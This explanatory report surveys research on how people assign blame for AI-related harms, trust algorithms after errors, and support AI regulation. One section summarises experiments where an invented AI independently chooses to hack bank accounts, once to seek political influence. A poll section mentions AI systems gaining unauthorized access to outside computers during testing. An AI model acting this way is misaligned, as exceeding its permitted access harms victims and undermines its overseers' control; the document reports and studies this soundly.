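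A Californian who says data centers are the main reason her rates went up is misattributing the increase, since wildfires account for far more of it. A Marylander who calls them a major reason for the increase since mid-2025 is at least partly right. "Major" is vague, but most people would count a third of an increase as major. The 26% who told Pew they weren't sure about data centers gave a sensible answer for much of the country.

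Other people who wrongly blame data centers for higher bills today may turn out to be right later. *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026) reports analysts' view that new customers used to help pay for the existing system, but that this pattern is breaking down because equipment such as turbines and transformers has become so expensive. In the earlier example, that moves a utility from the row with $100 million of new costs toward the one with $400 million. In a summary for general readers, Watten and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a period of modest construction and may not hold for the much larger data centers now being built for AI.

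Texas may be where the past and future effects of data centers on electricity bills differ most. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced there by 2030. The projects would draw almost as much power as the whole Texas grid uses when summer demand is lowest. In the main case, residential costs from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. Allowing new gas plants next to the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Companies often announce projects they never build, and with a quarter less data center capacity, the wholesale part of the increase shrank by about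 a third.

Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers could raise wholesale electricity prices nationwide by 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, and by 50% in the unlikely case that companies build everything planned and run it nonstop. A Texan who says that data centers have already raised her bill is probably mistaken, but she would have good evidence for saying that they will. Future bills also depend heavily on whether states make data centers pay the costs they create.

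AI is responsible for only part of these costs, because data centers also do other work, such as streaming video. Data centers used 1.9% of American electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, and Rivera Rivota and colleagues say that AI servers were one cause of the growth but not the only one. AI probably accounts for a larger share of the demand added since then. But the price studies count data centers as a group, excluding at most cryptocurrency. If data centers add $5 a month to a Maryland family's bill, these studies can't show how much of that is due to AI.

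## How people divide blame among an AI system, its user and its maker

People who agree that AI played a part in some harm can still disagree about whether to blame the system, its user or its maker. In experiments, people mostly blame whoever chose to do the harmful thing, and they judge a person more harshly than a machine for the same choice. They also blame the developer heavily if told it was careless. Studies of self-driving cars fit this pattern less well.

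### One bank hack, five experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave nearly 700 British and American adults versions of an invented story in which Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, the system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI, which is in effect the counterfactual test.

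In the first experiment, with 50 people, Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses hacking on its own. On average, participants rated the AI 80 and Brown 42 for causing the losses, and the AI 78 and Brown 45 for blame. The AI acted last, and only the AI broke the law or set out to hack anyone, so this version can't show which of these differences mattered most.

A second experiment, with about 160 people, helped to separate them. Some participants read that Brown had told the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. The AI still acted last and broke the law, but they now gave Brown a blame score of 87 and the AI 47, so choosing the crime evidently mattered more than carrying it out.

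Other participants read a version in which Brown told the AI only that he had promising political projects and wanted to pay for a campaign. The AI inferred that money would bring it influence, and picked the goal as well as the method. Its ratings were almost the same as when Brown had asked it for money. Brown's average blame rating was still 49. Answers varied widely, so the average probably combines people who thought he had done nothing wrong with people who thought he should have been more careful.

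Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles for another 160 people, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table combines these results with those of the second experiment.

| Who did what | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| The AI orders the hack, Brown carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| Brown asks for money, the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
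| The AI asks for money, Brown decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Brown gets more blame than the AI for each of these acts. For deciding to hack, his rating is 94 and the AI's is 74. For a vague request for money, his is 50 and the AI's is 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. However, the comparison is between two groups recruited separately. The second group averaged 45 years old and the first 38, so some of the difference could come from who took part.

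The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown orders the hack, and the developer knows from its own tests that the AI can suggest attacks on banks but releases it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, Brown asks for money and goes grocery shopping, and the developer never tests the system properly. Here the developer got the most blame (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36).

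Brown's rating of 36 was well below the 50 he got when the story left out the developer, even though he was now also at fault for leaving the AI unsupervised. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. The developer got about the same blame for skipping the tests as for ignoring their results, although participants thought it was less able to foresee the harm when it had skipped them. This suggests that a company would not reduce its blame much by avoiding tests that might reveal problems.

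When Brown ordered the hack, participants blamed him just as much even if they thought the losses were more likely to happen without him. They put that chance at about 24 out of 100 when the story left out the developer, and at 59 when they knew that the developer had released a dangerous system, perhaps because they thought someone else would have misused it. Their ratings of who "caused" the losses also seem to depend partly on fault. In the second experiment, they thought the losses were about equally unlikely without Brown and without the AI, but they rated Brown 82 as a cause and the AI 62. A poll question about what "caused" a harm may therefore collect some answers about who deserves blame.

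In the last experiment, another 160 people read about an AI with two parts: a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, the tool got 79 for blame, the language model 70 and Brown 28. A user who did the same thing got 50 when the AI was a single system. Participants could have given everyone 100, but they seem to have treated blame as something to share out. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI lowered its rating as a cause from 80 to 69, but the 69 is the language model's score alone. The average for the two parts is about 74.

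All five experiments used the same story about a crime and told participants exactly what each party had done. After a real incident, people seldom know what the user typed or what the developer's tests found. Those who distrust technology companies may assume the worst about the developer, and others may never think of the developer.

### Blaming the company

In August 2026, YouGov asked Britons about reports that AI systems had gained unauthorized access to the internet and to other organizations' computers during internal testing. Asked who bears the most responsibility for incidents like this, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system, 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose computers the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know. These answers add up to 99%, so either the AI itself was not an option or almost nobody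 chose it.

The result agrees with Carro and Lagnado's finding that people blame a developer heavily when they have the chance. But the poll question combined building and deploying, so it can't show whom people would blame if one company made a system and another used it carelessly. In the same poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage done by their AI, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. At least 8% of Britons therefore supported company liability without naming the company as most responsible.

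Whether people can blame the AI itself matters in court because nobody can collect damages from software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they can't. Suppose a man injures himself by following a chatbot's bad advice, and jurors assign 40% of the fault to the chatbot, 25% to its maker and 35% to him. If the court doesn't let jurors assign fault to the chatbot and they move its whole share to the maker, he can recover 65% of his losses. If they split its share equally between the maker and him, he ends up with 55% of the fault, and in many American states an injured person with more than half the fault gets nothing.

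### Drivers and self-driving cars

Brown and the AI were involved in a deliberate crime, but most accidents come from mistakes. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. One of them drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made an error.

In some versions, the driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the backup, and whether it was a person or a machine made no significant difference. In other versions, the driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup fails to step in, so both make a mistake. Participants then blamed the machine less than the person, by 17 points in one study and 13 in another.

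A machine driving alone got an average rating of 76 for such a crash. The rating fell to 60 when a person was supervising it, and to 49 when the person was driving and the machine was the backup. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain these differences. Awad and colleagues averaged ratings of blame with ratings of cause, and ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer, so the figures don't show how participants judged each one separately. In a third study, where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the gap between person and machine disappeared.

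Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the driver nor the car braked for a truck crossing the road. News coverage focused on the driver and spread an unfounded rumor that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. If jurors react the same way, carmakers will pay too little in damages for faulty systems and have less reason to fix them. Awad and colleagues therefore suggested that federal safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

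*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with ordinary human drivers and found the opposite bias. In two studies, people took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but they blamed the automated car more at every level of difficulty. Awad worked on both car papers, and Lagnado worked on this one and the bank experiments, so the conflicting results don't come from rival teams.

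### Less anger at a biased algorithm

In eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*). Their explanation is that people don't think a machine can want to hurt women. Consistent with this, participants were angrier when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had written the algorithm. In an experiment with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by the algorithm than by a person.

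This leniency extends to the company. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated. They also gave the company less credit when an algorithm rather than its employees had reduced inequality. It is reasonable to feel less anger at a machine with no motives, but excusing the company because its software has no prejudices is harder to defend. Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for a hiring test that rejects women more often than men, even if nobody meant any harm, unless it can show that the job requires the test.

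This makes the blind-spot view more worrying. If the rejected job applicant had known about the screening software, she might have stopped blaming the recruiter, but she might also have become less angry with the employer.

### Why the results differ

Most of these findings make sense if people look for a person at fault and for a bad motive. When a careless driver contributes to a crash, people can blame the driver, so they blame the machine less. Motive matters a great deal when people judge a crime or an act of discrimination, and they blame a machine less because they doubt that it has motives or could have refused an order. A driving mistake doesn't require a bad motive, so those doubts don't reduce the blame. People may even blame a machine more than a human driver if they expect machines to drive better, which would fit Franklin and colleagues' result.

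This account doesn't explain why Awad and colleagues found no difference when only one driver made a mistake. They averaged blame for the car with blame for its manufacturer, which may have hidden a difference, or the particular accidents may have mattered. Carro and Lagnado cite other experiments in which a robot got less blame than a person for the same decision in farming, but about the same in health care. A result from any one of these settings doesn't establish a general rule about AI.

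Findings about blame also depend on what a study measures, because someone can be calm about biased software and still want the company to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes earlier research in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of those accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a *moral crumple zone* is a person, such as a claims adjuster who must approve 200 software recommendations a day, who takes the blame when an automated system fails and so protects the system's reputation. This can happen by accident or because a company wants it to.

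In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of probation.

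Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since her whole job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job, and people are bad at staying alert while a machine does nearly all the work. The blame was misdirected only to the extent that it left out Uber's decisions. The person in a moral crumple zone therefore often has a little control but gets most of the blame.

The experiments suggest that blame depends on whose mistakes people know about. Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the machine less when a person had also made a mistake, as Vasquez had. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user less when they learned that the developer had been careless. After a real accident, the public usually hears about the person first. After the Tempe crash, federal investigators took about 20 months to finish the report that criticized Uber's safety practices, and by then many people had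 probably made up their minds.

### England's "mutant algorithm"

Officials can also shift blame the other way, from people to a machine. In 2020, the government canceled A-levels in England, the exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical formula to calculate grades, which students received in August. Schools Week (2020) reported that the formula had lowered 39.1% of the grades proposed by teachers, most of them by one grade. After several days of protest, the government abandoned the calculated grades and accepted the teachers' grades. Later that month, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told students that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

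The formula was much simpler than a chatbot, and many people wouldn't call it AI. Teachers ranked their students in each subject, and the formula used that ranking to give out grades in line with those earlier students at the school had earned, with some adjustments. Put simply, if one student in ten at a school usually got an A, a class of 30 would get about three As, and the student ranked fourth would get a B however good she was. For very small classes, the formula relied more on the teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

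The formula did roughly what the government had ordered, though the word "mutant" suggests that it had gone wrong in a way nobody intended. On March 31, education secretary Gavin Williamson's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020) directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained to the House of Commons Education Committee that this made many individual injustices unavoidable (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020).

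Taylor described 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, 200 of them would do badly in the exam and get a B. To keep the usual distribution, the formula also has to give 200 of them a B, but without an exam nobody can tell which 200. If it picks them at random, 160 of those 200 would have earned an A, and 160 of the 800 who get an A would not have, so 320 grades are wrong. Giving everyone an A would produce only 200 wrong grades, all too generous, but it would also raise the number of As by a quarter, which Williamson wanted to avoid.

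Taylor told the committee that it was wrong to think a better algorithm would have made the grades fair. He had an interest in defending Ofqual's work, but independent evidence supports his view. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed the grading models in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The models differed in their details, but all four lost the public's confidence.

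Ministers had also been warned. Ofqual's first choice had been to hold exams with social distancing, and it wrote on March 16 that it might be impossible to adjust teachers' estimates fairly for all students. On August 7, it briefed the prime minister's office about the risk to unusually strong students at schools with weaker results. Asked by a committee member when the algorithm had mutated, Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's director of research, said she didn't believe it had.

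By the counterfactual test, the algorithm caused the lower grades, since the teachers' proposals would otherwise have stood. But Johnson misdirected the blame when he faulted a formula for a choice his own education secretary had made. The Department for Education (2020) had shifted blame more subtly by pointing out that Ofqual, an independent regulator, had devised the model. That was true, but it left out Williamson's instruction. Labour's education spokesperson, Kate Green, objected that ministers had set out how they wanted the algorithm to work (quoted in Trendall, 2020, *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle*).

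Ofqual deserves some of the blame too. Taylor accepted that it had decided the formula's design. It knew that about 0.2% of the results looked anomalous but left schools to challenge them on appeal. Officials bore most of the consequences. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned, and Johnson effectively sacked the education department's top civil servant, according to the Irish Examiner's *Boris Johnson faces backlash after blaming ‘mutant’ algorithm for grades debacle*. Williamson kept his post for another year.

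### The strike on a school in Minab

Letters and testimony show who decided what about England's grades, but the public has no comparable record of the strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The American military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November,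 the Pentagon had not released its findings.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Suppose an old database listed the school as a military building, the software passed the listing along, and an officer approved the strike without time to check it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people would have shared the work. A human would have made the final decision, but that officer could still be a moral crumple zone. The public can't tell whether AI changed the outcome or whom to blame without knowing who had to keep the database current and how long anyone had to review each target.

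## How trust changes after an algorithm makes a mistake

People are less outraged by an algorithm that discriminates than by a person who does, but they can be quicker to stop relying on an algorithm than on a person after a mistake. In experiments from 2015, many people who had watched a statistical model make errors switched to a human forecaster who made bigger ones. Later research found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice if they haven't seen it fail, and that the general preference for humans has weakened. One algorithm's failure can also lower trust in others, so people who wrongly blame one system may start avoiding another that works well.

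### Betting against a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw real former students' applications, including test scores and work experience, and guessed how each student had ranked among classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model that forecast the same rankings from the same information.

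Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate they had been. Others watched the model make 15, others saw both their own results and the model's, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or the model's for ten rounds that paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

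People who had skipped the practice stage chose the model more often than themselves, while most of those who had watched the model during that stage chose themselves. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. This preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well is called *algorithm aversion*.

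The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, and in a task about airline passengers where people's forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. The effect was sometimes small. Among participants in the largest airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% chose it if they had.

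Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. In the admissions study, people who had skipped the practice stage thought the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer 47% of the time, but the model's earnings imply a true rate of about 18%. People who had watched only the model make forecasts put the figure at 28%, which was closer. But they had not learned that their own forecasts were also worse than they expected. They thought these would succeed 33% of the time, when the true rate was about 14%.

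That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had seen both sets of results still tended to bet on themselves, even though they thought the model would succeed 37% of the time and they would succeed 32% of the time.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated this figure, and others read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

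The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The average score was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for other people's. So someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice, but only to 149 if the same advice came from other people. Logg and colleagues call this *algorithm appreciation*. They also found it when people predicted how popular songs would be and whom someone would find attractive. Other researchers, asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer human advice.

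The two sets of results are mostly compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had the people in the 2015 experiments who skipped the practice stage, and they too favored the model. Most of the 2015 experiments also asked people to choose between an algorithm's judgment and their own, and people tend to give too little weight to anyone else's advice. When Logg and colleagues offered that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

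Trust also depends on the type of task. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a human expert more than an algorithm in 77% of the tasks considered. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined more than 160 studies to identify these tasks. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people preferred AI only if they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment. They liked it for predicting sales but not for diagnosing skin cancer. A recruiter may accept software that ranks résumés because the work seems routine, while an applicant may object to it because she wants someone to consider her as an individual.

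People may also accept a flawed algorithm more readily if they have some control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three experiments that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. But *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025) found that letting people customize a decision aid had no significant effect on their trust in it.

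### Evidence from 2025

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded slightly more negatively to AI than to humans. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen rating of a human would be more favorable than a randomly chosen rating of AI roughly 56% of the time. The gap was close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence. It was larger for robots, and for uses such as transportation and public safety.

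That average covers general attitudes to AI, and people could like AI as much as humans but still forgive its mistakes less. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tested reactions to mistakes directly in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. In one experiment, 594 people read about either a college admissions officer or a computer program that had failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Some read that most colleges relied on officers, and others that most relied on algorithms. Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistake was from 1 to 6, then recommended either officers or algorithms for the state's next five-year plan.

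| Usual method and who made the mistake | Seriousness and concern | Recommended that method anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Officers usual, officer erred | 4.23 | 55% |
| Officers usual, algorithm erred | 5.01 | 11% |
| Algorithms usual, officer erred | 4.60 | 18% |
| Algorithms usual, algorithm erred | 4.91 | 19% |

People judged the algorithm's mistake more harshly whether or not algorithms were the usual method, but the gap was much smaller when they were, and the difference in recommendations disappeared. Part of this was prudence, because the story also told participants that colleges depended on the usual method and that developing an alternative would take time and money. Still, the result suggests that people will become more forgiving of algorithms as they get used to them.

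An experiment with language models found that people didn't punish AI more than humans for errors. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) showed 900 people short records of successful and failed predictions. Everyone saw the same records, but some thought they came from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, some from human forecasters and some from dice. The difference between a good record and a bad one mattered more for human forecasters than for AI. Participants also learned how well they had decided when to rely on the predictions, and learning they had done badly didn't turn them away from AI any more than from humans. However, the predictions concerned stock prices, which few people expect anyone to get right every time.

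General aversion to AI has become weak, at least in experiments. In some settings, people still react more harshly to an algorithm's mistakes than to a human's, particularly where they expect a human to do the job. There is too little evidence to show whether people usually react this way when a language model makes a mistake.

### When distrust spreads to other systems

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether a failure by one government algorithm makes people expect failures from others. In one of the paper's 13 experiments, some participants read a news story, based on a real case, about a state algorithm that cut a disabled Arkansas woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Others read the same story with a state employee in place of the algorithm.

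Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm or a different employee was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the employee. The researchers found similar gaps for unemployment benefits, fraud checks and consumer complaints. People who worked or had trained in technology also showed the effect, and in another experiment, knowing more about AI made no difference.

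Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are. In one experiment, they told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as the rating for an employee.

Generalizing from one algorithm to another is sometimes sensible. If Kentucky had bought the same software as Arkansas, the failure in Arkansas would be a strong reason to worry, whereas one employee's carelessness is little evidence that another is careless. Longoni and colleagues reply that government systems are unlikely to be similar because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. That argument would be weaker for agencies whose systems all run on the same language model.

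The Arkansas experiment also had no group that rated Kentucky without first reading about a failure, so people may have already expected more errors from algorithms. But the gap remained when participants in other experiments learned that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong.

Both groups in the Arkansas experiment read about the same loss of care, and the only difference was what the story blamed. So even if officials wrongly blame software for an employee's mistake, people may become warier of unrelated software in another state. Boris Johnson's remark about a "mutant algorithm" may have lowered trust in other government systems in this way.

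This kind of distrust could lead families to lose money they are entitled to because of a mistake by an unrelated program in another state. In another experiment, parents and pregnant women read that an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated payments to poor families. They then rated how unlikely they would be to apply for the same aid in their own state if they needed it. The average was 3.97 out of 7 when an algorithm had made the mistake and would also handle their claim, and 2.93 when it was a person in both cases.

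### Too little trust and too much

*Trust calibration* is how closely people's trust in a system matches its actual reliability. Suppose officials who decide benefit claims are right 75% of the time. One office could replace them with Program A. It is right 90% of the time, but people trust it as if it were right 60% of the time. Another office could replace them with Program B, which is right 60% of the time but trusted as if it were right 90% of the time. Each office uses whichever option people trust more.

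| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 90% | 60% |
| Trusted as if right | 60% | 90% |
| The office uses | Officials | Program B |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | 250 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions with the better choice | 100 | 250 |

Each office makes 150 avoidable wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. But average trust in the two programs and their average accuracy are both 75%, so a poll about "AI" in general could fail to show that trust doesn't match accuracy for either program.

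People can underestimate a program's accuracy when they blame it for failures it did not cause. Suppose Program A gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong during a trial, and claimants also blame it for 300 late payments caused by a staff shortage. They count 400 failures and conclude that it works 60% of the time. People can also overestimate accuracy when they miss a program's failures or blame someone else for them. If Program B gets 400 of 1,000 claims wrong, but 300 of those claimants never find out or blame a careless official, people count only 100 failures and conclude that it works 90% of the time.

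Even people who see every failure may not adjust their trust enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who expected it to work 90% of the time and didn't mind risk would pay up to 45 cents.

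| Success rate people saw | Bid that would match it | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 cents | 27 cents | 54% |
| 70% | 35 cents | 24 cents | 48% |
| 50% | 25 cents | 21 cents | 42% |

The tool's success rate fell by 40 percentage points from the best version to the worst, but the rate implied by the bids fell by only 12. People undervalued the best version most. Some may have bid low because they disliked gambling or doubted their own ability to write the instructions the tool needed. The experiment also didn't include a human helper, and people might have bid just as cautiously on one.

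Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, but found no significant difference in the bids. This conflicts with research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), which found that people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. If that research is right, a widely shared screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word could make people underestimate how well it does other tasks, such as summarizing a long report.

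### Distrust and support for regulation

These experiments measured which forecaster people would bet on, how much advice they would take and whether they would apply for benefits. They did not measure support for regulation. People may simply avoid an algorithm they distrust, and they may still want the government to test one they trust, as they do with medicines they take every day. Even the question about the state's five-year admissions plan concerned which method colleges should use, not what rules should apply to it.

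Distrust may matter more for regulation when people can't avoid the system. A participant who doubted the admissions model could bet on her own judgment instead. As Longoni and colleagues point out, people who need unemployment benefits usually can't choose whether a person or a program calculates them. They can only accept the system, go without the money or try to get the rules changed. Distrust could plausibly lead some of them to support regulation, but the experiments didn't test this.

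One result suggests that people might be reassured by a rule requiring a person to make the final decision. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that a person would do so with an algorithm's help, the expected likelihood of errors fell from 5.39 to 4.30, slightly below the rating for a person working alone. But participants weren't told how much time that person would have for each case. A claims adjuster who must approve 200 recommendations a day also makes the final decision, with little time to check each one. A law that required only a human signature could make people trust the software more without making it more accurate.

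## Whether blaming AI raises demand for regulation

People who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want it regulated. But in experiments, naming automation as the cause of a layoff has mostly not raised support for limiting automation. A warning about future job losses raised demand for government action in one experiment, but the effect was gone two months later. Nearly all of this research concerns jobs, and much of it concerns factory robots rather than AI.

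### Who wants regulation

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about AI, even after allowing for age, education and income. Political ideology, trust in government and trust in technology companies made no significant difference. Occupation didn't either, although AI threatens some jobs much more than others.

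People who know more about AI want more regulation than people who know less, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main source of demand. However, someone can know a lot about AI and still be wrong about what it has done. For example, a programmer who understands language models may still overestimate how many layoffs they have caused.

The link between perceived risk and support for regulation doesn't show that one causes the other. People who already favor rules may describe AI as dangerous when a pollster asks. Distrust of companies could also produce both opinions. Suppose a town has 100 residents who distrust companies and 100 who trust them. Among the distrustful, 80% blame AI for layoffs and 80% want it regulated. Among the trusting, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that, within each group, blaming AI has no effect on whether a person wants regulation. Across the whole town, 68% of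 the people who blame AI will still want regulation, compared with 32% of those who don't, and the 36-point gap will come entirely from the difference in trust.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented policies. Policies that put safety ahead of innovation did better by 12 percentage points, and the preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. But the experiment randomly varied the policies, not people's beliefs about risk, so it can't show whether those beliefs caused the preference.

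Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, tried to map how opinions about AI depend on one another. They used a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023 to build a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the first helps to predict the second. The diagram breaks the probability of any combination of answers into steps. A small network with three answers might look like this:

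P(votes left, finds EU rules too lax, wants legal requirements) = P(votes left) × P(finds EU rules too lax, if votes left) × P(wants legal requirements, if both)

If half of people vote left, 60% of those find the rules too lax, and 95% of that group want legal requirements for AI, then 28.5% of all people fit all three descriptions.

In the real network, support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The link with views of the EU rules is unsurprising, since anyone who finds the planned rules too weak presumably wants rules. The arrows also look more causal than they are, because Cremaschi and colleagues decided in advance that voting intention could influence opinions about AI but not the other way round.

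Politics mattered in this survey but not in Lundgren and Tallberg's. Their results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys took place more than two years apart and used different questions, and one covered a single country.

### A politician's warning

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a survey experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some randomly chosen participants read a statement by a fictional politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted that automation and AI would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both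 to protect workers and to promote the technology.

Among people who read no statement, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |
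| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say, had no clear effect. Their conclusion that turning AI into a political issue makes people less willing to act therefore holds only for the first two statements. Saying yes also took little effort. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% then did, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read.

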